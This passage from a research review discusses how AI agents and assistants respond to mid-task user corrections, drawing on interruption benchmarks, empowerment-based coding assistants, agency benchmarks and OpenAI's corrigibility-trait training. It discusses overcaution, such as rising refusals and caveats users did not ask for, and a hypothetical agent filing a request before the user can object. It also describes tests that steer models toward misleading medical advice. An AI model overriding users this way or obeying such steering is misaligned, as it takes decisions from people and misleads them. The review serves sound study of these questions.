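A model that has to respond this fast can't also spend minutes on a hard problem. Thinking Machines therefore pairs this interaction model with a background model that reasons, searches and uses tools. The interaction model passes on the whole conversation, keeps talking to the user, and brings the results into the conversation as they arrive. A user who changes their mind can tell the interaction model at once, but this only helps if the change reaches the background model and changes its work.

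The published benchmarks mostly concern the conversation itself:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Thinking Machines | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1 | Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 0.57 s |
| FD-bench v1.5 | Handling of interruptions, "uh-huh", side conversations and background speech | 77.8 | 54.3 |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Intelligence and instruction-following in spoken conversation | 43.4% | 48.5% |

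The other top-scoring model on Audio MultiChallenge, a version of GPT-Realtime-2.0 that reasons at length before answering, took 1.63 seconds to reply on FD-bench v1.

Thinking Machines also built two tests. In TimeSpeak, the model has to speak at times the user sets, for example by reminding them to breathe every four seconds. In CueSpeak, it has to react while the user is still talking, for example by supplying the right word whenever the user slips into another language. An answer counts only if both its meaning and its timing are right. Three other tests use video and check whether the model can count exercise repetitions aloud, answer a question once the answer appears on screen, and say when an action starts and stops.

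These are good tests of whether a user can interrupt and whether the model responds at the right moment, but they don't test whether a long task changes course. An assistant could stop talking immediately, say "Sure, a rent reduction", and still let its background model finish the repair request.

### What agents do with the message

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, inserted each message directly into the agent's context. This ruled out delivery problems, so any later failure was a failure to act on the message.

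Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting service, a shop, a shop's administration pages and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message that together meant the same as the original. The researchers then checked the results by hand. The later message could be one of three kinds:

- an addition, which supplies a detail that the opening request left out,
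- a revision, which corrects a detail that was wrong,
- a retraction, which removes a requirement that the user no longer wants.

An agent first worked through the opening request without interruption. The researchers then replayed that run up to 60% of its length, inserted the message, and let the agent continue. They scored both runs against the user's final goal. The uninterrupted run's score shows how often an agent would meet that goal without the message.

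Each cell gives the success rate without the message, then with it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

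All six models used the new information, and most recoveries came within about ten actions, but even the best model failed nearly half the time. It's hard to say how much of that failure the interruption caused, because the study has no runs in which the agent received the complete request at the start. Without that comparison, an agent that mishandles interruptions looks the same as one that is bad at using websites. Laban and colleagues did include it when they split requests over several messages.

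Another weakness of the retraction column is that Opus solved 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without seeing the message, although Zou and colleagues wanted every message to be essential. In those cases the extra requirement evidently made no difference to the result. Of the 21 retraction tasks that Mistral solved without the message, it failed 10 when it received the message, though some of these reversals may be chance.

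A map task illustrates the typical failure. A user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent starts planning a route from downtown Pittsburgh. The user then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum. An agent that fails may acknowledge the change, but it leaves downtown in the "From" field and reports the times for the old route. A successful agent replaces the starting point and has the site recalculate the route before answering.

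### The cost of recovering

Additions barely changed the average number of actions, but they made some models write much more. Haiku's output rose from 3,896 tokens per task to 5,595, while Opus's rose only from 1,635 to 1,773. Much of the extra writing was wasted. In the 99 addition tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens when it received the message.

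The published averages show agents taking fewer actions after retractions than in uninterrupted runs, but the retraction figures apparently count only the actions taken after the message arrived. For Opus the average fell from 20.2 to 12.1. The message arrived 60% of the way through the original run, after about 12 actions, so a total of 12.1 would leave almost none for the remaining work. If the figure covers only that remaining work, Opus needed about 24 actions in all. The uninterrupted agent was also pursuing a request with an unwanted restriction, which may have kept it searching for something that wasn't there.

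The effect of interrupting late depends on the model. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when interrupted a fifth of the way through and 57% when interrupted four-fifths of the way through, while Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models perform worse with late interruptions, but the evidence is shaky because three rows of their results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical in every digit.

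They also split each request across three messages of mixed kinds, all of which were needed to complete it. Opus succeeded 21% of the time after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three. A rise was expected because each message contained something the agent needed, but DeepSeek's success rate fell slightly, from 21.2% to 20.6%, with the third message.

These models date from 2025, and current ones are considerably better at long tasks. The benchmark is also easy in one respect, because Zou and colleagues chose interruptions that don't invalidate earlier progress. An agent might have to correct a field in a form, but it rarely has to reverse something it has already done.

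### Training an agent to change its target

*STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training signal for this problem. Its agents are small language models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Search-R1, the usual method for training such agents, uses an answer-quality reward. It gives the agent one question and rewards a correct final answer.

Thakur and colleagues found that agents trained this way often stick to an earlier question, a failure they call answer-target anchoring. In one example, a user asks whose body the climber Conrad Anker found. While the agent is searching, the user asks which mountaineer took part in the first three British expeditions to a major Himalayan peak, and then which mountain they were attempting. The Search-R1 agent looks up the expeditions and finds that they went to Everest. It then reasons that it has to say whose body Anker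 found, and answers "George Mallory".

SteerSearch puts such interruptions into the training itself:

1. The agent starts on the first question, and reasons and searches as usual.
2. After a random number of steps, the training program inserts the user's next question. Everything the agent has found stays in its context.
3. If the agent has already answered an earlier question, the program deletes that answer and gives the agent no credit for it.
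4. This continues until the last question. The agent then has up to four more steps, and if it still hasn't answered, it must do so without searching further.
5. Only the answer to the last question earns the reward.

The random timing stops the agent from learning when to expect an interruption. Deleting early answers matters because the agent seems to return to the old question when it sees a finished answer to it. When Thakur and colleagues left the old reasoning and answers in place, their Qwen3-4B agent's score on interrupted questions fell from 44.6% to 37.1%. Leaving in only the reasoning lowered the score by two points.

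Of the 40,000 training examples, 24,000 had interruptions and the rest were single questions. The Search-R1 agents trained on 40,000 single questions. Before that, both kinds of agent had learned by imitation from the same 4,000 examples, half of which had interruptions, so the Search-R1 agents had seen some too.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions that require several facts.

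| Model | Search-R1, single question | Search-R1, interrupted | SteerSearch, single question | SteerSearch, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 11.1 | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.0 | 15.1 | 38.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.3 | 35.0 | 42.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.5 | 36.6 | 42.3 | 44.6 |

The two smaller Qwen2.5 agents lost more than half their accuracy when they received the same problem as a series of interruptions instead of a single question. SteerSearch recovered most or all of the loss without making the agents worse at single questions. The stronger Search-R1 agents lost much less to begin with, so the method may matter less for large models.

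The 7B model gives the most direct evidence about answer-quality rewards. Before training, it answered 21.8% of both single and interrupted questions correctly. Search-R1 training, which rewards correct answers to fixed questions, raised its accuracy to 38.0% on single questions but lowered it to 15.1% on interrupted ones, so the agent became better at its task but harder to redirect. This result comes from a single run, and the decline didn't occur at every model size. The 3B and 14B models improved slightly on interrupted questions after the same training.

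The advantage of SteerSearch over Search-R1 is better established. Over three runs of the 3B model, SteerSearch averaged 34.5% on interrupted questions and Search-R1 averaged 13.3%. SteerSearch agents had also trained on questions broken into simpler steps, which might have helped regardless of when the steps arrived. To check this, Thakur and colleagues trained Search-R1 agents on the same broken-down questions but presented all the steps at the start. Those agents scored 17.3% with the 3B model and 34.3% with Qwen3-4B, still 14 and 10 points behind SteerSearch. Both kinds of agent received the interrupting messages in the same way during the test, so the remaining gap comes from training, not the interface.

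### Rewarding the turn itself

A reward for the last answer doesn't tell the agent where it went wrong. Thakur and colleagues therefore tried adding a bonus for reasoning that moves toward the new question. A separate model measures how similar two pieces of text are in meaning. If $h$ is the agent's reasoning after an interruption, $p$ is the list of the user's questions including the new one, and $n$ is the list without it, then

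$$\Delta = \text{sim}(h, p) - \text{sim}(h, n), \qquad \text{bonus} = 0.1 \tanh(\lambda\, \Delta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how sharply the bonus responds, and $\Delta$ is averaged if there are several pieces of reasoning. Suppose the reasoning has a similarity of 0.8 to the list with the new question and 0.7 to the list without it. With $\lambda = 5$, the bonus is about 0.046. If the agent goes on reasoning about the old question, the bonus becomes a small penalty. No single interruption can add or subtract more than 0.1.

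The bonus raised the 3B agent's score on interrupted questions from 31.3% to 39.6%, but Qwen3-4B's only from 44.6% to 45.1%. Every other version of the bonus that Thakur and colleagues tried on Qwen3-4B lowered its score slightly. An agent could also earn the bonus by restating the new question, even if it never answered it. The researchers report that with the bonus, the 3B agent stayed with the old question after 3.6% of interruptions, down from 15.3%. But they measured this with the same similarity model used to award the bonus, so the rise in correct answers is better evidence.

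### Steps, additions and changes of mind

The interruptions in this benchmark are mostly steps toward the original answer. In one chain, the first question is when the author of the poem "Annabel Lee" enlisted in the army, the next is who wrote the poem, and the last is what year Edgar Allan Poe enlisted. In all eight example chains in the paper, the last question has the same answer as the first. The later questions can reveal part of the solution, which probably explains why some SteerSearch agents did better with interruptions than without them.

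A test on about 200 conversations written by people comes closer to real redirection, since the topics shift from one question to the next. Thakur and colleagues inserted each question while the agent was still working on the previous one. As judged by GPT-5.5, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 30.2% after training with SteerSearch and 6.4% after training with Search-R1. For the 3B model, accuracy was 25.9% with SteerSearch and 11.9% with Search-R1. SteerSearch training evidently carries over to questions that people wrote, though the agents trained with it were still wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

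The reward is also always for answering the latest question, but a user who interrupts may be adding to an earlier request. "Start from Randyland" makes sense only as part of the earlier request to compare walking and driving. An agent has to combine the two messages, and training that rewards switching to the newest one gives it little practice at that. This training also gives it no practice with interruptions that are mistaken or that come from someone other than the user, such as an instruction hidden in a web page.

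SteerSearch trains an agent to drop an old goal and reuse what it has found. It does not train the agent to reverse its own actions, because searching Wikipedia leaves nothing to undo. An agent that had already submitted the tenant's repair request would need to withdraw it, if the website allowed that. Whether the tenant could still change course would then depend on what the agent did before the interruption, and a reward for the final answer gives the agent no reason to preserve that option.

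## Rewards for the user's own ability to act

An agent that submits the repair request before the tenant can object has made the tenant's decision for them. It may have guessed correctly what the tenant wanted, but rewarding correct guesses gives it no reason to wait. Some researchers instead train assistants to leave decisions to the user, and one way to define that goal is to measure how much the user's choices still affect what happens.

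### Counting choices in bits

Empowerment is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. Suppose a tenant uses a web form with four buttons, each leading to a different outcome. Anyone who sees the outcome can tell which button the tenant pressed, so if all four are equally likely, the tenant has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. If all four buttons file the same repair request, the outcome doesn't depend on the tenant's choice, and the tenant has 0 bits. If two buttons file a repair request and two file a rent claim, the tenant has 1 bit.

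For an action $a$ and a later state $s'$, the general formula is

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s'), \qquad I(a; s') = H(s') - H(s' \mid a)$$

$H(s')$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, and $H(s' \mid a)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Buttons that worked at random would produce varied outcomes but no empowerment, because knowing which button was pressed wouldn't help predict the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways a person might choose actions, so the formula measures what they could do, whether or not they would do it.

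The formula doesn't include what the person wants. This is attractive for training because the assistant doesn't have to know the user's goal, but it also means that more empowerment isn't always better. A choice among 16 fonts for the letter is worth 4 bits, while the choice between a repair and a lower rent is worth only 1. Sending the letter also closes off options, even though the user wants to send it.

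The main alternative is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. The assistant has to infer the goal from the person's behavior and act on that inference. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the tenant wants a repair, it can ask, or fill in the address, which helps either way. At 99%, it would probably file the request. An assistant that maximized the tenant's empowerment would fill in the address and leave the final choice to the tenant, however confident it was. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) treats empowerment as a special case of the assistance game, with the user's range of influence as a proxy for the unknown reward.

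### Writing only the predictable part

Ellis and colleagues work on coding assistants that suggest the next piece of a program as the programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Asking a question first would avoid the mistake but interrupt the programmer. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious part and then stop:

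1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model compute how probable the rest of the program is, one token at a time.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch after the cut.

In symbols, the length of the stretch is

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

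where $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ sets the threshold. With $\eta = 0.32$, the stretch must have a probability above $2^{-0.32}$, or about 80%.

Suppose a programmer has typed the start of a loop, `for i in range(`. With invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

| Next token | Its probability | Probability of the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.95 | 0.95 |
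| `)` | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| `:` | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| new line | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| `if` | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The assistant learns to finish the first line and stop, which leaves the programmer to decide what the loop does.

The threshold doesn't always fall at a real choice, because small uncertainties add up. If each token is 97% probable, the stretch ends after seven tokens even if none involves a decision. The method also trains the model to imitate existing text, without a reward in the strict sense. Empowerment is the reason for choosing where each example ends.

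### From predictability to empowerment

The link between the threshold and empowerment depends on several assumptions. Ellis and colleagues start from "effective empowerment", which is the information that the programmer's next token carries about the later text. This can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

$$I(\text{next token}; \text{later text}) \;\le\; H(\text{next token})$$

They then estimate that uncertainty from a single example, as $-\log \hat\pi$ of the token the programmer wrote. This assumes that the language model's predictions roughly match a person's choices, and that one token is a usable sample. They acknowledge that the approximation is rough. The derivation also covers only one token, while the method selects whole stretches of tokens.

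The inequality gives only an upper limit. It shows that predictable text can't carry much of the programmer's influence, so the assistant can safely write it, but it doesn't show that unpredictable text matters. For example, whether a programmer calls a variable `total` or `result` is hard to predict and affects the later text wherever the name appears, but the program runs the same way.

Effective empowerment also differs from the original measure because it depends on what people usually do instead of what they could do. If programmers press the first of the four buttons 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the original formula gives 2 bits, but the effective version gives about 0.24. An assistant using the effective version would therefore have little reason to leave that choice open, and the few programmers who wanted another button would have to undo its work.

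### Simulated and real programmers

The training data consisted of solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems, written by another language model, Gemma-3-27B. The researchers didn't filter the solutions, so many may have been wrong. The same model played the programmer in the main test. On each of 554 problems, it could accept or reject a suggestion, add up to ten tokens of its own, and repeat this up to 50 times.

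Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved, then the percentage of suggestions accepted:

| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.4 / 38.3 | 9.2 / 40.0 | 8.6 / 31.2 |
| Untrained, suggestions cut at 10 tokens | 6.4 / 64.9 | 9.0 / 58.2 | 6.2 / 53.0 |
| Trained to write the next 10 tokens | 6.2 / 26.8 | 10.1 / 36.7 | 10.1 / 46.1 |
| Empower | 17.6 / 67.0 | 17.8 / 63.0 | 17.0 / 65.9 |

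Choosing where to stop evidently helped beyond making suggestions shorter, because cutting them at ten tokens made them more acceptable without solving more problems. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, Empower again solved the most problems, but its lead with Qwen3-8B was small (21.8% against 19.8%, each with a standard error of 1.9 points). The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a model trained by imitation. In its tables, the gains over training on the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191%.

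Two features of the simulation favor a cautious assistant. The simulated programmer couldn't change code that was already in the file, so accepting one bad suggestion could ruin the program. The programmer also never worked alone in any run, so an assistant that helped would look the same as one that merely did less damage.

The study with 18 people avoids the first problem because participants could delete suggestions they had accepted. Each person spent 25 minutes on a small Python problem without help, such as simulating a walk across a grid with lava squares. They then spent 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

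| Measure | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions shown per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.015$), though the difference in relevance could be ($p = 0.24$). People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and left them less to clean up. It's less clear whether they liked it because it stopped at the right places, since no assistant in the study made equally short suggestions with different stopping points. Ellis and colleagues didn't report whether the participants solved the problem sooner.

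After a pilot study, the researchers had raised $\eta$ from 0.32 to 4 for this comparison, which lowers the required probability from 80% to about 6%. A suggestion with a 6% probability isn't necessarily a wild guess, because any exact string of code becomes less probable as it gets longer, even when it is unsurprising. But in the loop example, this assistant would continue past `if` into code that determines what the loop does. The version people preferred therefore did considerably more than fill in near-certain text.

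### When stopping is a nuisance

Stopping early spares the user wrong guesses but also loses the benefit of right ones. Suppose a right guess at the rest of the tenant's paragraph saves a minute and a wrong one takes two minutes to repair. Guessing then saves time on average if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the assistant is about to file a form that the tenant can't withdraw, a wrong guess does far more harm, and the assistant should stop much sooner. Empower applies the same threshold to every choice, regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do.

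The right stopping point also depends on how the person is working. A programmer typing in an editor can carry on from half a line, and the study's participants had already spent 25 minutes thinking. But a tenant who asks a chat assistant for a letter will be annoyed if it stops after "I am writing to request". Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to writing assistance and to agents that use applications, but they tested only competitive programming.

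### Judging support for agency

Another approach is to describe the behavior that leaves people in charge and have a language model check for it. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. They test six behaviors of chat assistants that they think support it. The table gives the average over 25 models:

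| Behavior | What the simulated user writes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A decision in which an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, conflicts with money or another usual benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false statement and no request | 39.6% |
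| Defer important decisions | A plea for the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A study question that asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the model become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behavior and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped similar ones into 500 clusters, and took the most central message from each. Another model, o3, then judged replies to these messages, starting each reply at 10 points and deducting some for each listed fault. In one test, a student asked for help understanding why a statistic keeps falling, but didn't want it explained directly. A reply that suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions scored 10, while one that simply explained the statistic scored 0.

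The judge's verdicts agreed moderately with people's. The researchers had 468 people rate 900 of the replies and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The gap may partly reflect how little people agree about what supports agency, so the judge's higher score doesn't make it an authority on the question.

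No developer's models did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and led on deferring important decisions, with 59.5% compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they did worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's, because they more often steered users with unusual values away from those values. xAI's models were the best at correcting misinformation.

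Agency support didn't consistently rise with capability. Twelve older models scored below 10% on asking clarifying questions, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. But Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for the Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. These models are now more than a year old, but such a sharp drop between generations suggests that developers' choices matter more than general ability.

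Following instructions didn't reliably produce high scores either. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that xAI's models, known for having few guardrails, did well on the four behaviors that mostly fit with doing what users ask, but worst on deferring decisions and maintaining social boundaries, which require refusing a user's request. An average over all six behaviors therefore combines scores for following the user's wishes with scores for resisting them.

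### Could the score be a reward?

Using the benchmark as a reward would be technically easy, since the judge already scores every reply, but Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers shouldn't optimize for it. Every message in the clarifying-question set lacks something crucial, so a model that replied to everything with a sensible question would score well. Every message in the set on important decisions calls for handing the decision back to the user, so reinforcement learning on these tests would probably produce an assistant that always asks questions and never makes decisions.

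A developer could reduce this problem by pairing each message with one that calls for the opposite response. For example, one user would ask whether to quit their job, and another would ask the assistant to just pick a restaurant. But someone still has to decide which choices are too important to delegate. In the benchmark's tests, the user says they will act on the model's answer and gives reasons for wanting one, such as stress, but a model that complies loses points. This scoring puts the judge's standard of agency above the user's explicit request, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer the lower-scoring assistant. An experienced user may know that a request is ambiguous and still want the best single answer.

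Each test also consists of one message and one reply, so the tests can't show whether a user who insisted would eventually get a decision, or whether one who accepted advice could later change course.

### Training for corrigibility and other traits

OpenAI has gone further and trained a model on judged traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used 15 traits, including truthfulness and fairness. Three of them bear directly on leaving decisions with people:

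- corrigibility, which here includes remaining steerable, finding out what the user intends, and accepting correction or shutdown,
- option-preserving patience, which means taking account of delayed effects and the value of keeping future options open,
- bounded initiative, which means moving an unclear task forward in steps that people can review and reverse.

For each example, a language model received a trait and one of 12 subject areas, such as health or law, and wrote a realistic conversation involving a difficult choice. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's usual mixture. A comparison model was trained on the usual mixture alone, with the same amount of computing power.

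On new conversations of the same kind, the comparison model scored 0.264 for corrigibility, the lowest of the seven traits tested, and the trait-trained model scored 0.468. The gain was just as large on conversations where neither model refused, so refusals don't explain it. But the score covers both following a user's corrections and accepting shutdown, so it doesn't show which improved. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit, such as deception and reward hacking, and significantly worse on three.

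As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative tests, this model showed no significant improvement, while the trait reward significantly improved seven. The gain therefore came from what the reward measured, not from exposure to the conversations. The tests covered subjects such as deception, health advice and unnecessary requests for clarification. They didn't include the corrigibility score, so the control doesn't show that an ordinary helpfulness reward fails to teach corrigibility.

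In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with open models. OpenAI hadn't released its training data, so they made their own and mixed it with standard tasks that had verifiable rewards. They trained for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. On GPT-OSS-20B they reproduced the main results, including better trait scores in new subject areas and more resistance to harmful role-play prompts.

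The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, or that newer models had less room to improve. A developer could fix the first problem with better data, but not the second.

### Steerable in which direction?

According to OpenAI's post, the trait-trained model stayed steerable in beneficial directions and became harder to steer toward harm. OpenAI tested this by placing instructions before health conversations. An instruction to give misleading medical guidance lowered the trait-trained model's average score from 0.455 to 0.336, a smaller drop than the comparison model's, which fell from 0.395 to 0.144. An instruction to be careful and open about uncertainty raised both models' scores by about 0.09.

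The second instruction is a weak test of user control because it asks for the kind of answer the trait training already rewarded. A better test would use harmless requests that go against the training, such as asking for a shorter answer with fewer caveats. On a general instruction-following test, the trait-trained model scored 0.176 and the comparison model 0.164, a difference that could easily be chance. In ordinary chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

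Two of the published examples show how this can affect users. In one, a person who is stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, says they don't need a doctor and asks only for calm films to watch. The comparison model lists films. The trait-trained model first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the person to get medical advice, then suggests films. Few people would object to that warning. In the other, someone whose eyes itch every spring asks for a definitive diagnosis, and the trait-trained model says it is most likely hay fever but that it can't diagnose them for certain. The caveat is accurate, but the user had asked for an answer without one, and the risk to their health was much lower.
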